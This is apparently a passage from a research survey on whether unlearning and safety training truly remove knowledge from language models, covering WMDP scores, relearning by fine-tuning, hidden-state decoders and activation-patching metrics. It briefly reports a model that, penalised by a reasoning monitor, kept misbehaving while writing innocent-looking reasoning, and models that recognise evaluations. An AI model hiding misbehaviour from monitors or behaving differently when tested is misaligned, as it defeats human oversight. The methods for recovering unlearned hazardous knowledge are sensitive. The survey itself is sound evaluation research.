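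Unlearning reduced Qwen3.5-4B's rate of compliance with 519 harmful requests from 17.92% to 1.54%, a relative fall of 91.4%. Its accuracy on the 1,987 cybersecurity questions in WMDP fell only from 49.32% to 48.01%, a difference of 26 questions.

The second change is still small after correcting for guessing. If a model either knows an answer or picks at random among four, the share it knows is (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75. That share fell from 32.4% to 30.7%, so the model lost about a twentieth of the answers it had known. Ronchetti concludes that the training mainly taught the model to refuse and did not erase the facts. Someone who had already narrowed a problem to a few options could still use the model to find the right one.

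Ronchetti's results for other models support this reading. The table shows each score before and after the same kind of unlearning. Qwen's compliance figures come from a second measurement in the study and are somewhat higher than those above.

| Model | Complied with harmful requests | WMDP-Cyber accuracy | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.5% → 3.9% | 49.3% → 48.0% | 73.9% → 72.9% |
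| Gemma-3-4B | 30.6% → 23.3% | 41.1% → 40.6% | 57.1% → 56.3% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 98.8% → 99.6% | 42.7% → 42.1% | 58.0% → 58.2% |
| Granite-4.2-3B | 78.0% → 66.9% | 38.4% → 28.1% | 52.4% → 32.3% |

The training data contained no refusals. Ronchetti suggests that when training makes technical text less probable, a model that already refuses some requests refuses more of them instead. SmolLM3 almost never refused before training, so it continued to comply.

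Granite had the opposite problem. Its WMDP score fell almost to the level of guessing, as it would after successful unlearning, but its score on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, also fell by 20 points. The training had damaged the model generally, or at least its ability to answer multiple-choice questions. Granite still complied with two-thirds of the harmful requests. In every version where the WMDP score fell substantially, MMLU fell too.

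### What each format can see

The compliance score in Ronchetti's study records whether the model attempted an answer, not whether the answer was good. A model with no knowledge of hacking would count as fully compliant if it invented instructions, while a model with expert knowledge would score zero if it always refused. The score therefore measures how readily a model complies with plain requests, and is a very poor measure of whether unlearning has erased any knowledge.

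WMDP scores don't depend on a model's willingness to help, but they measure only whether it can recognise the right answer. Picking the right step from a list of four is easier than writing out a working attack, so a model could lose some of its ability to help an attacker while keeping its score. The gap between the multiple-choice and written results may therefore reflect some loss of skill as well as new refusals. The two formats also used different questions, so a cleaner comparison would test the same facts in both, with a subject expert marking the written answers for accuracy.

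Open-ended results also depend heavily on the prompt. When Ronchetti placed one harmless question and answer on a related topic before each harmful request, the unlearned Qwen model's compliance rose from 1.54% to 15.80%. Two or four such examples had slightly less effect. The parameters did not change, so the 1.54% describes the model's response to one kind of prompt. The example also roughly doubled the original model's compliance.

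A developer who wants to stop casual misuse of a hosted model could reasonably care most about compliance, measured with several kinds of prompt. If the developer plans to publish the parameters, the WMDP score is more relevant, and by that measure Qwen retains almost all of the knowledge tested.

### A low score with the knowledge intact

A low WMDP score is harder to interpret. In *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026) lowered Zephyr-7B's WMDP-Cyber accuracy from 43.10% to 26.47%, close to guessing, without changing any parameters. MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.90% to 58.05%.

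Turani and colleagues' method adds a filter that compares each prompt with a stored list of topics. When a prompt matches, the system changes the model's activations at one layer as it runs, turning them away from the direction associated with that topic. Anyone who can remove the filter gets the original model back, so they recommend the method only for models whose parameters stay private. Someone who saw only the two benchmark scores couldn't tell that the original model was recoverable, and the result would look better to them than most of Ronchetti's.

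The team also tried the same filter with an ordinary refusal. The models had learned facts about fictional authors, and whenever a prompt matched the filter, the system added an instruction to refuse. The team measured forgetting by the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, regardless of what it would have written. On a scale from 0 to 1, where higher means more forgetting, the refusal scored 0.13 and the change to the activations scored 0.68.

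An instruction to refuse leaves the correct answer fairly probable, so scoring by probability can reveal a fact that the refusal hides. Turani and colleagues use this to distinguish a guardrail from effective unlearning. But the activation method also left the facts in the parameters, so neither a low probability nor a low WMDP score proves erasure. To distinguish erased knowledge from hidden knowledge, a researcher has to examine more than the model's answers, for example by decoding its hidden states or briefly training it again.

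### A change that benchmarks missed

Probes can also find changes that benchmarks don't measure. In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) studied three instruction-tuned models from the Llama and Gemma families. They asked each model, and a version of it in which they had undone the effect of safety training, to rate from 0 to 10 the extent to which various things have minds. The last column gives the average ratings of 500 people in the United States.

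| Subject | Safety-trained | Effect undone | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 2.17 | 4.77 | – |
| Chatbots | 2.41 | 4.39 | 2.57 |
| Other technology | 1.88 | 3.66 | 1.86 |
| Non-animal nature | 2.26 | 4.33 | 2.36 |
| Animals | 4.04 | 5.59 | 6.25 |
| Humans | 7.00 | 7.57 | – |

Every increase was statistically significant except the one for humans. Belief in God and in the supernatural also rose. But scores on two tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think and believe, changed by only −1.43 and +0.17 points, neither of which was significant, and accuracy on a selection of MMLU questions did not change. A developer who checked only benchmarks would have concluded, perhaps correctly, that safety training had not affected how the model reasons about minds, but would have missed a large change in what its answers describe as having a mind.

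Developers have reasons to discourage a model from claiming to be conscious. Lower ratings for animals are probably an unintended side effect, and they could matter if the model gives advice about animal welfare. We would need a separate test to find out whether they change its moral judgements. The probe also can't establish that the change is a loss. After safety training, the models' ratings were much further below people's than before for animals, but very close to people's for technology.

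The evidence has some weaknesses. A model whose safety training has been undone isn't the same as one that never had any, so the figures may include effects of the undoing itself. Ratings also rose for nearly everything, so the altered models may just have become more likely to give high numbers. Asking them to rate the same things for durability would have helped to check this. The team used durability questions when comparing internal representations, where they found no significant shift, but not for the ratings. A difference that isn't significant may also still be real. Kaplan states how large a change could remain undetected, and doing the same for the theory-of-mind results would have made them easier to interpret.

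### Why a probe needs a control model

Comparing a fine-tuned model only with the original doesn't show which part of the fine-tuning caused a change, so Kaplan's experiments included a control. They used 6,000 medical questions, each with a correct answer and a subtly harmful one. One version of each model was trained on the harmful answers, and the control was trained on the correct answers to the same questions, with everything else about the training unchanged.

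With step-by-step reasoning switched on, Qwen3.5-9B originally refused 87.1% of harmful requests. The version trained on harmful advice refused 62.3%, a fall of 24.8 points. The control, trained only on good medical advice, refused 78.6%, so about a third of the fall also occurred without harmful advice.

That 8.5-point fall in the control was within the noise for such a small set of requests, but other falls were larger. The control version of Llama 3.1 8B refused harmful requests 19 points less often than the original, and with reasoning switched off, the Qwen control refused them 31 points less often. Kaplan hadn't planned these comparisons and calls them exploratory, but they agree with earlier findings that fine-tuning on harmless data weakens refusals.

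Internal measurements need a control at least as much as behavioural probes do. In Qwen, training on correct advice, the control, shifted an internal measure associated with power-seeking, and harmful content added a further shift about half that size. Yet the control model's behaviour did not become less aligned.

For alignment fine-tuning, a suitable control would be a copy of the reference model trained on the same number of ordinary, helpful conversations, of similar length and format, with no refusals. Suppose a model stops naming methanol's hazard after refusal training. If the control has stopped too, the refusals probably aren't the cause. If only the safety-trained model has stopped, they probably are, though the model may still know the fact and be withholding it. The control helps developers decide what to fix, but the comparison with the reference model still matters because users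 experience the total change, whatever caused it.

### When a clean result misleads

Even a well-controlled probe describes a model only in the setting tested. Kaplan also trained versions of Qwen on mixtures of correct and harmful advice. With reasoning on, the version trained on three-quarters harmful advice had a tendency to decline extra resources or power that was only 1.2 points below the control's, which is within the noise. The gap was 30.4 points when reasoning was turned off, even though the parameters were the same. In another experiment, as few as 256 tokens of reasoning cut the gap from about 21 points to 5.

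The model did not seem to be concealing bad intentions, since fewer than 2% of its replies combined misaligned reasoning with an aligned answer. The training examples may have mainly changed the model's direct answers because they contained no reasoning. If so, alignment fine-tuning on short dialogues might also change direct answers more than reasoned ones, so a knowledge probe should test the model both with and without reasoning. A fact that appears only with reasoning has not been erased, but users won't see it if their version of the model answers directly.

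Training can also make what a model writes an unreliable guide to what it does. Kaplan cites a 2025 experiment in which Baker and colleagues used one model to monitor another's written reasoning for misbehaviour, and penalised the second model during training whenever the monitor caught it. The penalised model learned to keep misbehaving while writing reasoning that looked innocent. A probe based on admissions of misbehaviour could have recorded an improvement although the misbehaviour continued. A probe for hazardous knowledge could fail in a similar way if training penalises the words used to score it.

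A model may also behave differently because it suspects it is being tested. Models can often recognise a test, according to a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues that Kaplan cites. In one case, an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested doesn't always change the result. Two language models rated how much Kaplan's prompts looked like tests, giving an average of 6 out of 7. The prompts that looked most like tests showed no less change than the others. This is only mildly reassuring, because nearly all the prompts looked like tests, leaving few natural ones for comparison.

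If a model suspects a test, it has another possible reason to refuse or answer badly when asked about hazardous knowledge, so a refusal or bad answer is even weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone. When a probe tests knowledge that protects people, a suspicious model may look harder for the poison in a disguised request than it would in an ordinary conversation about cleaning products. The probe would then overstate how well the model protects people.

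## How can one tell erased knowledge from hidden knowledge?

A researcher can test in two ways whether a model still stores a fact that it no longer gives. The first is to try to bring the answer back by changing the prompt or briefly training the model on related material. The second is to try to decode the fact from the model's hidden states, the activations it computes at each layer. If either works, the fact probably survived, provided that the test itself did not supply it. If both fail, the fact may be gone, or the methods may have been too weak to find it.

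Changing the prompt is the easiest recovery test. Eight worked examples in the prompt restored most of the arithmetic ability that some instruction-tuned models seemed to have lost. Brief training can restore knowledge that no ordinary prompt reaches, but it can also teach the model that knowledge again, so recovery after training doesn't prove that the knowledge was only hidden.

### Recovery by brief training

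Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, designed a test that largely avoids this problem. They invented 200,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birthday, a university and an employer. They trained a new model on ordinary sentences about 100,000 of these people, then trained it to answer questions about the same people. Finally, they trained it to answer questions about 20,000 people who were not in the earlier training data.

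Within the first 150 training steps on the new people, accuracy on the old ones fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. The team took copies of the model saved throughout this training, trained each for one pass on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. Copies from the first 150 steps returned to nearly 100%, and the final copy rose from about 20% to 96%. The recovered scores require the whole answer to be correct, while the lower ones require only the first token to be correct, so the comparison probably understates the recovery.

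Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting. The extra training can't have taught the model the missing answers, because the attributes are random and one person's birthday can't be inferred from another's. A model that had lost the second half of the answers would have scored close to zero on them.

Real facts are not random, so splitting them in half is less convincing. A model that has just relearned what antifreeze does to the kidneys can make a better guess about methanol. A developer can control for this by giving the same training to a similar model that never learned the subject. Only the tested model's advantage over that model then counts as recovered knowledge.

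A relearning test without such controls can easily exaggerate how much knowledge survived unlearning. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) applied several unlearning methods to a version of LLaMA-2-7B that had learned a set of news articles. It then fine-tuned the unlearned models on a small part of the same articles and measured how closely each model could continue the articles word for word. The original model scored 56.3. A model unlearned with a method called NPO rose from 0.3 to 41.5, which on its own would look like recovery. Two others rose to 73.2 and 78.9, well above the original, so the fine-tuning must have taught them some of the text.

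The same doubt applies to another of Zheng and colleagues' results. They trained LLaMA-2-7B-Chat on ten examples of absolute obedience, and its refusal rate on a set of harmful requests fell from 100% to 0%. Training on ten refusals brought the rate back to about 99%. The original safety training may have survived, but refusing is one general behavior, and ten examples might be enough to teach it from scratch. Giving the same ten refusals to a model with no safety training would help show which explanation is right.

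### A collapse that reverses itself

If a fact returns without any training on the old subject, that is even better evidence that it was hidden. Palit, Draye and colleagues produced such a case in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* (October 2026). They trained a small transformer on facts about two groups of 2,000 invented people, A and B, until it recalled every fact. For each attribute, they had randomly split the possible answers into two pools, one for each group, so people in group A might all come from one set of cities and people in group B from another. They then trained the model on 500 new people whose answers all came from B's pools.

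Recall of group A went through three phases:

1. **Collapse.** It fell to 12% within about 50 steps, before the model had learned most of the new facts.
2. **Recovery.** It partly returned as the model learned the new facts, although nothing about group A appeared in the training.
3. **Erosion.** It then declined slowly and did not come back.

The first model had only attention layers. In a second model, which also had the feed-forward layers of an ordinary transformer, recall fell to 53%, recovered to 93% and then declined to 75%. The collapse barely affected Group B. When the new answers came from both pools, recall declined slowly without collapsing.

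At the lowest point in the first model, the correct city still ranked first within A's pool for 86% of the facts, but cities from B's pool now outscored all the cities in A's pool.

### Why old facts move together

Palit and colleagues explain the collapse with a much simpler memory. Each fact has a key, a vector that represents the question, such as where a named person was born:

k = √α · μ + √(1 − α) · e

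The vector μ is the same for every fact, e is a random vector specific to each fact, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the keys have in common. The memory multiplies the key by a matrix to get a hidden state, rescales that state to a fixed length, and multiplies it by a second matrix to get a score for each possible answer. Transformers do this rescaling, called normalisation, in every block.

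When the memory learns a new fact, training changes the first matrix along that fact's key. This also moves the hidden state of every old fact, by an amount that depends on how much the two keys overlap. Random vectors with many dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another, so the overlap between any two keys is close to α. Every old hidden state h therefore moves in nearly the same way:

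rate of change of h ≈ −α · (average error on the new facts)

The error here is the gradient, the direction in which changing the hidden state would increase the loss. The new answers all come from B's pool, so every error pushes towards that pool, and the old facts move along with the new ones. If the new answers came from both pools, the errors would point in different directions and mostly cancel.

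Suppose that for someone in group A, the model scores Boston at 5, Chicago at 3, and Lyon, a city from B's pool, at 2. If the common shift adds 4 to every city in B's pool, Lyon rises to 6 and the model answers wrongly. Boston still scores higher than Chicago, so the information about this person is intact.

Normalisation is what lets the shift reverse. Because the hidden state has a fixed length, a larger shared part leaves less room for the part that belongs to the individual fact. Write s for the size of the shift and σ for the size of the individual part. The shift grows when the following expression is positive and shrinks when it is negative:

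σ · g − s · m

Here g is how much the shared direction favours the right answers to the new facts over the model's current predictions, and m is the same advantage for the individual parts. At first g is positive because the shift moves predictions into the right pool of answers. It soon falls to nearly zero because the shift doesn't help select an answer within that pool.

The value of m starts out negative because the model is confidently wrong about people it has not been trained on. The shift reduces the loss by drowning out these wrong guesses, so it keeps growing. Once the model has learned the new people, m turns positive and the shift drowns out correct answers, so training shrinks it for both old and new facts. When the team removed normalisation from the memory, recall of the old facts collapsed and never recovered.

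The recovery is incomplete partly because the pull that shrinks the shift weakens as the model stops making mistakes on the new facts, and partly because the second matrix keeps some of its bias towards B's pool. Each old fact also moves a little in its own direction, because its key overlaps more with some new keys than with others. Nothing reverses these individual movements, which cause the erosion.

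The team tested the explanation by subtracting the shift. In the first transformer, they measured how the answer scores had changed for every fact about group A, averaged these changes for each attribute, and subtracted the average. The collapse disappeared, leaving only the slow decline. In the version with feed-forward layers, recall at the lowest point rose from 53% to 99%. The subtraction can't have supplied the answers, because it made the same correction for everyone's birthplace.

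CKA would correctly show little change during such a collapse, because its centring removes any common shift. A measure that tracks the average activation could get this wrong. For example, *Real-Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Wang, 2025) defines true forgetting as a movement of more than 0.3 in the average activations on a task. By that rule, a large common shift would count as true forgetting even though it erases nothing. The rule could also miss erosion, because movements in different directions partly cancel in the average.

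### One direction in a pretrained model

Palit and colleagues also tested OLMo 2 1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on 422 real facts about topics such as companies and citizenship, and it got 87% of them right. They then fine-tuned it on new facts whose answers did not overlap with the old ones. In one set of runs, they assigned invented people random employers, cities, nationalities and languages. In the other, they matched real products with manufacturers that the model did not already know.

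At several points, the team compared each of 112 weight matrices with its original version. They split the change in each matrix into directions and subtracted the largest, which according to the theory should contain the common shift early in training. This direction made up only about 15% of the squared size of a typical change. As a control, they subtracted a random direction of the same size. The table shows how many of the old facts the model recalled.

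| New facts | Training steps | No edit | Largest direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 28% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 38% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 73% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 55% |

Removing the largest direction restored about two-thirds to all of the lost recall, while removing a random one did nothing. With new facts about invented people, training alone also brought back some of the old facts, but with new facts about products, recall of the old facts kept declining. Palit and colleagues suggest that this is because a product is a clue to its maker, as a car is to a carmaker, so the shared direction stays useful and training never removes it. The two sets of new facts differ in other ways too, so this explanation is less certain than the effect of removing the direction.

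The edit also lowered recall of the new facts, from 100% to 66% in the last row, so it might simply have returned the model to an earlier stage of training. To check this, the team found the point in training at which the unedited model had also recalled 66% of the new facts. At that point it recalled 72% of the old facts, compared with 79% for the edited model. The gap was larger at an earlier stage.

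A harder objection is that the edit restores part of the original model, much as averaging old and new parameters does, so the recovered facts might come from that part. This seems unlikely to explain most of the recovery, because one direction in each matrix has little capacity to store hundreds of unrelated answers.

The experiment by Palit and colleagues covers one pretrained model and simple factual recall, and none of the training was alignment fine-tuning. Refusal training might well cause a similar shift, since harmful requests have a lot in common and refusals often begin the same way. If it does, the theory suggests more refusal training would not reverse the shift, because the shared direction alone already produces the desired response.

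### Keeping a skill but never using it

A model can even stop using an old behaviour completely while a perfect version of it remains available. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, proved this in March 2026 for a model that mixes two kinds of output:

q(y) = β · old(y) + (1 − β) · new(y)

Here q(y) is the probability of an output y, and β is the weight on the old behaviour. Both components already match their distributions exactly, and training can change only β. The theorem covers supervised fine-tuning on new data alone, which minimises the KL divergence from the new data to the model. This loss always rises with β, so training pushes β steadily towards zero. The result holds for any two different distributions.

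If the old and new outputs never overlap, any probability β that the model assigns to the old behaviour raises the loss, because the training data never contain that behaviour. The loss is log(1/(1 − β)), which is 0.69 nats when β is 0.5, 0.11 when it is 0.1, and zero when it is zero. It does not depend on how well the model could perform the old behaviour.

Mixing old examples into the training data fixes the problem, as mixing in pretraining text partly did for InstructGPT. If old examples make up 5% of the data, the best value of β is 5%.

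Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan also show that minimising reverse KL, which they use to represent reinforcement learning, preserves the old behaviour. But the target distribution there already includes the old behaviour, while the supervised training had only new data to learn from. The comparison is therefore less favourable to reinforcement learning than it looks.

The theorem treats a language model as two separate components with a single setting that controls the balance between them, a structure real models don't have. It also assumes that the old behaviour survives intact, so it can't show that knowledge survives in practice. It does show that a model that almost never displays a skill can still be fully able to use it under the right conditions.

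### Hazardous knowledge that comes back

For a developer who publishes a model's parameters, the most worrying recovery test is the ordinary fine-tuning users will do anyway. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on three recent open models in October 2026. The researchers applied nine unlearning methods, then fine-tuned each usable result on 250 million tokens of general instructions with the life-science portions removed.

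The table shows accuracy on the biology questions in WMDP, where guessing scores 25%. RMU is an unlearning method that pushes a model's hidden states on hazardous text towards a random direction. Gradient difference raises the loss on hazardous text while keeping it low on other text.

| Model and treatment | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, original | 83.2% | 84.0% |
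| Qwen3.5, RMU | 44.1% | 78.3% |
| Intern-S2, original | 83.4% | 84.5% |
| Intern-S2, RMU | 37.4% | 82.0% |
| Gemma 4, original | 78.9% | 78.8% |
| Gemma 4, RMU | 29.2% | 60.8% |
| Gemma 4, gradient difference | 28.6% | 77.4% |

After correcting for guessing, the unlearned Qwen model's score was about a third of the original model's. Fine-tuning on material that was supposed to contain no biology raised it to about 92% of the original's. The Gemma model unlearned with gradient difference scored close to chance before fine-tuning and recovered almost completely afterward.

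The same training barely changed the original models' scores, which suggests that it did not teach the biology. This control is not conclusive, because a model that already knows most of the answers cannot improve much by seeing them again. A model of similar ability that had never learned the biology would be a better control. Removing life-science material from the training data gives stronger evidence, because general instructions are unlikely to teach a model so much specialised biology.

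The results for cybersecurity are harder to interpret. RMU had lowered Qwen's score from 57.6% to 27.5%, and fine-tuning raised it to 40.6%. This recovery is smaller, and some of the gain could be new learning, because removing life-science text would not have removed material about computing.

Jin and colleagues propose a different way to remove knowledge from mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Their method, REX, adds new experts, trains the model to send hazardous text to them, and then deletes them. It also applies a light version of RMU to what remains. On Qwen3.5, this lowered the biology score to 32.4%, and putting the deleted experts back raised it to 80.8%, so most of the knowledge was in those experts.

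After the 250 million tokens of fine-tuning, REX's score on Qwen3.5 was 42.8%, far below the best rival's. But the team fine-tuned REX with the hazardous experts attached and deleted them afterwards, so anything those experts relearned disappeared with them. An outsider who downloads the public model would train it without those experts, and this comparison doesn't show how well the removal would hold up in that case. On Intern-S2, REX's score rose from 29.6% to 55.0% even with the hazardous experts deleted after fine-tuning.

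### Reading the hidden states

Decoding avoids changing the model, but different decoders miss different kinds of information. The simplest decoder, a linear probe, multiplies each number in a hidden state by a weight, adds up the results, and uses the total to predict a label, such as whether a substance is poisonous. A researcher trains the weights on some labeled examples and tests them on others. A linear probe can miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form.

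The logit lens passes the hidden state from a middle layer through the model's own output layer, skipping the layers in between, and lists the most probable tokens. It needs no training, so it can't learn the answers itself, but it can easily miss information that later layers would have to convert into words.

A trained generative decoder replaces the model's output layer and learns to write full answers from the hidden states of a chosen layer. It can find more hidden knowledge than the other two methods, but it also has far more capacity to learn the answers itself during training.

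Reisizadeh and colleagues used generative decoders on models that had unlearned three kinds of material: facts about invented authors (the TOFU benchmark), news articles (MUSE), and the hazardous biology in WMDP. For all three, the decoders recovered information that many of the models no longer gave in their answers. For example, when asked what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish, three models that had unlearned the news articles answered 2004, 2001 and 2000. Decoders reading a layer near the end of the same models gave the correct answer, 2005.

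RMU had the lowest WMDP score of several methods on multiple-choice questions, and earlier work with linear probes had found little knowledge left in the hidden states of RMU-trained models. The generative decoder recovered considerably more knowledge. A linear probe's failure to find knowledge is therefore poor evidence that the knowledge is gone.

Reisizadeh and colleagues also prove that a model's output can reveal almost nothing about a fact that its hidden states still contain. The output layer gives every token a score, and the probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. Suppose one direction in the hidden state separates poisons from safe substances, but moving along it adds 3 to every token's score. The probabilities stay the same, so the answers don't reveal the distinction, but a new decoder could still read it from the hidden state. The proof shows that knowledge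 can be hidden this way, but it doesn't show that unlearning methods do so.

### Did the decoder learn the answer itself?

Reisizadeh and colleagues trained each decoder on 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest, so it could not memorise the test answers. This control is useful but incomplete, because TOFU has 20 questions about each invented author. If questions about one author appear in both the training and test sets, a decoder can learn details in training that help it guess the test answers.

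A better baseline would be the same decoder trained on a model that never saw the material. Such a model is easy to get for TOFU because its questions are about fictional authors. The main results compare decoders with the unlearned model's own answers and with decoders for the original model, so they don't show how well a decoder could do on a model that never had the knowledge. Another check, based on a 2019 paper by Hewitt and Liang, is to train the decoder on randomly assigned answers. If it learns those nearly as well as the real ones, its success on the real ones is weak evidence that the model still holds the knowledge.

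Some indirect evidence suggests that the decoders did find stored knowledge. The team developed an unlearning method that also trains the model to defeat the best available decoder. After relearning on part of the news articles, the model scored 26.8 for word-for-word recall, compared with 39.5 for the next best method. Making knowledge harder to decode thus seems to make it harder to relearn. The team reports a 61% reduction compared with a method called SAM, but the scores in its table, 26.8 and 41.3, give a reduction of only 35%.

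### Models that refuse equally but differ inside

Decoding can also distinguish models that refusal tests would not. In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of each of three small Qwen1.5 models. One version learned from 1,000 safe responses to harmful requests. The other first learned to comply with 1,000 harmful requests and then received the same safety training. After training, both versions complied with fewer than 0.5% of the requests in a standard test.

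The team then decoded the 20 most probable words from many layers as each model answered. They used a refined logit lens that estimates how later layers would transform the hidden state. A language model judged whether each word named a harmful goal or a means of achieving it, without being told which version the word came from.

The versions that had once learned to comply produced hazardous words slightly more often at all three sizes. They averaged 0.07 to 0.11 more hazardous words per list of 20, or about one extra word in every 9 to 15 lists. The difference was not consistent across subjects. For example, it was reversed for cyber abuse in the 7-billion-parameter model. With the ordinary logit lens, the difference was much smaller, and it disappeared in the smallest model.

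The difference in history also affected how the models responded to further training. After the team trained both versions of the 4-billion-parameter model on 200 harmful examples, the version with the harmful past complied with 44.8% of requests, compared with 32.9% for the other. After 1,000 examples, the two were almost equal.

This is good evidence that models with equal refusal rates can differ internally, but much weaker evidence about hazardous knowledge. A model needs the concept of phishing to recognise that it should refuse to help with it, so finding "phishing" in its hidden states during a refusal doesn't show that it could run a successful scam. Human reviewers confirmed that nearly all the explicit hazard terms they checked were relevant to the prompt, but that doesn't show what the model was using the terms for.

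### Can the model use what a decoder finds?

Information in a hidden state may have no effect on the model's answers, so a researcher has to change it to find out. Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues described in 2021, removes the decoded information and checks whether the model's behaviour changes. Palit and colleagues instead removed what seemed to be hiding the facts in OLMo 2, and the model gave the correct answers through its own output layer. Removing the random direction had no such effect, so the recovery depended on what they removed and not merely on disturbing the weights.

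If a decoder can read hazardous biology from a model's hidden states, the developer should not assume that the knowledge is gone, even if the model can't currently use it. But training a decoder requires correct answers, which an attacker may not have. The fine-tuning that restored the WMDP scores did not need them, so it better reflects the risk to a published model.

If knowledge protects people, the model has to give it in its own answers, without examples, extra training or edited weights, so a successful decoder is not enough.

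## Do the proxies agree when they are run on the same models?

Proxies often give contradictory results for the same model. To tell which is right, a researcher needs models whose true loss of capability or knowledge is known. Shenfeld and colleagues compared several predictors of forgetting on the same networks, but only in a toy task with pictures of digits. Unlearning research offers a better comparison, in which a researcher can teach one group of language models invented facts, train a second group without them, and check which measurements distinguish the two groups.

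### Models with a known answer

Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, built such a test from TOFU, the benchmark about invented authors. They chose 400 questions about 20 of the invented authors as the target facts and trained 60 versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta. Thirty versions were trained on the target facts, presented as the original questions and answers, as paraphrased answers or as biographies. The other 30 were trained on the rest of TOFU, in some cases with wrong answers to the target questions or biographies of real celebrities added. This variety prevents a metric from succeeding just by detecting a familiar format.

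Faithfulness is how well a metric separates models with the knowledge from models without it. Its score is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen model with the knowledge scores higher on the metric than a randomly chosen model without it. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

Robustness is whether the metric's result holds when the model changes. Dorna and colleagues took models that had unlearned the facts according to a metric, and changed them in two ways. One change was compressing the parameters to 4 bits each, which adds no information, so facts that were really gone should not reappear. The other was one round of training on the target facts. A model that had lost the facts should learn them about as fast as one that never had them, so if the metric's score rises much faster, its first result was probably wrong. The team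 excluded models that had lost more than 20% of their general performance, because nobody would use them.

The combined score is the harmonic mean of the individual scores, so it is low if any one of them is low. This keeps a useless metric that always gives the same number from scoring well just because it is perfectly robust.

Of the 12 metrics in the study, extraction strength did best overall, with 0.92 for faithfulness and 0.79 for robustness. It measures how little of the correct answer a researcher has to supply before the model completes the rest exactly. The truth ratio, which compares the probabilities of a correct and an incorrect answer, was the most faithful at 0.95 but scored only 0.59 for robustness. ROUGE, which measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one, scored 0.79 for faithfulness. A model can gain ROUGE points for writing "The author's full name is"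 even if it then gets the name wrong.

The choice of metrics also changed which unlearning method looked best. When Dorna and colleagues scored eight methods on forgetting and general performance, gradient difference came first with 0.87. When they added a privacy score, it came last with 0.009. The privacy score measures how closely a model's confidence on the target text matches that of a model that never saw the text. Gradient difference had suppressed the target answers so strongly that the model did not resemble one that had never learned them.

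### Patching hidden states between models

Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, repeated the test with 20 metrics, including a new one. Their new metric uses three models: a full model that learned all the facts, a retain model that was never trained on the target facts, and the unlearned model under test. Like Du and colleagues' causal tracing, it copies hidden states, but it copies them between two models processing the same text.

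Suppose the correct answer to a question about an invented author's genre ends with "historical fiction". The score for that fact takes five steps:

1. The full model reads the question and the correct answer, and the researcher records the log-probability it gives to each token of "historical fiction".
2. The full model reads the text again, but at one layer the researcher replaces the hidden states that predict those tokens with the retain model's. The log-probability usually falls, because the retain model doesn't know the fact. Call the average fall per token d₁.
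3. The researcher does the same with the unlearned model's hidden states. Call this fall d₂.
4. The ratio d₂/d₁, limited to between 0 and 1, is the share of the fact that unlearning has erased at that layer. If it is 0, the full model can still read the fact from the unlearned model's states. If it is 1, those states are no more useful than the retain model's.
5. The researcher repeats this at every layer and averages the ratios, giving more weight to layers with a larger d₁ and ignoring those where it is 0.05 or less.

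The model's overall score is its average over all the questions. As a check, the team scored models trained without some of the target facts. One trained without a tenth of them scored 0.153, and one trained without half scored 0.496.

The "historical fiction" example comes from a model trained to prefer "I don't know" to the correct answers. At layer 13, patching in the retain model's states lowered the log-probability by 1.299 nats, while patching in the unlearned model's states lowered it by 0.299, a ratio of 0.23. The score across all layers was 0.209, so most of the fact had survived. A similar score based on the logit lens was 0.801, which would suggest that most of it was gone. The logit lens reads the hidden state directly, so it can miss a fact that unlearning has put into a different form, whereas patching first runs the state through the full model's remaining layers.

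### Twenty metrics on the same models

Lee and colleagues measured faithfulness on 30 models with the knowledge and 30 without it, and robustness on 150 models unlearned by eight methods. The table shows seven of the 20 metrics, and higher scores are better throughout.

| Metric | Faithfulness | Robustness | After compression | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | 0.971 | 0.932 | 0.968 | 0.900 |
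| Logit lens | 0.927 | 0.879 | 0.959 | 0.812 |
| Extraction strength | 0.891 | 0.859 | 0.970 | 0.770 |
| Truth ratio | 0.947 | 0.379 | 0.996 | 0.234 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.816 | 0.757 | 0.924 | 0.642 |
| ROUGE | 0.722 | 0.333 | 0.934 | 0.203 |
| CKA | 0.648 | 0.026 | 0.997 | 0.013 |

With 30 models in each group, 900 pairs can be made of one model that has the knowledge and one that lacks it. Patching would put about 26 of those pairs in the wrong order, the truth ratio 48 and CKA 317. With so few models, the difference between patching and the truth ratio could be due to chance, but the difference between patching and CKA is far too large to be chance.

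The probability of the answer is 1 divided by the model's perplexity on that answer. This is close to the best case for perplexity, because the researcher already knows which text contains the fact. Answer probability still separated the groups less well than four other metrics in the table.

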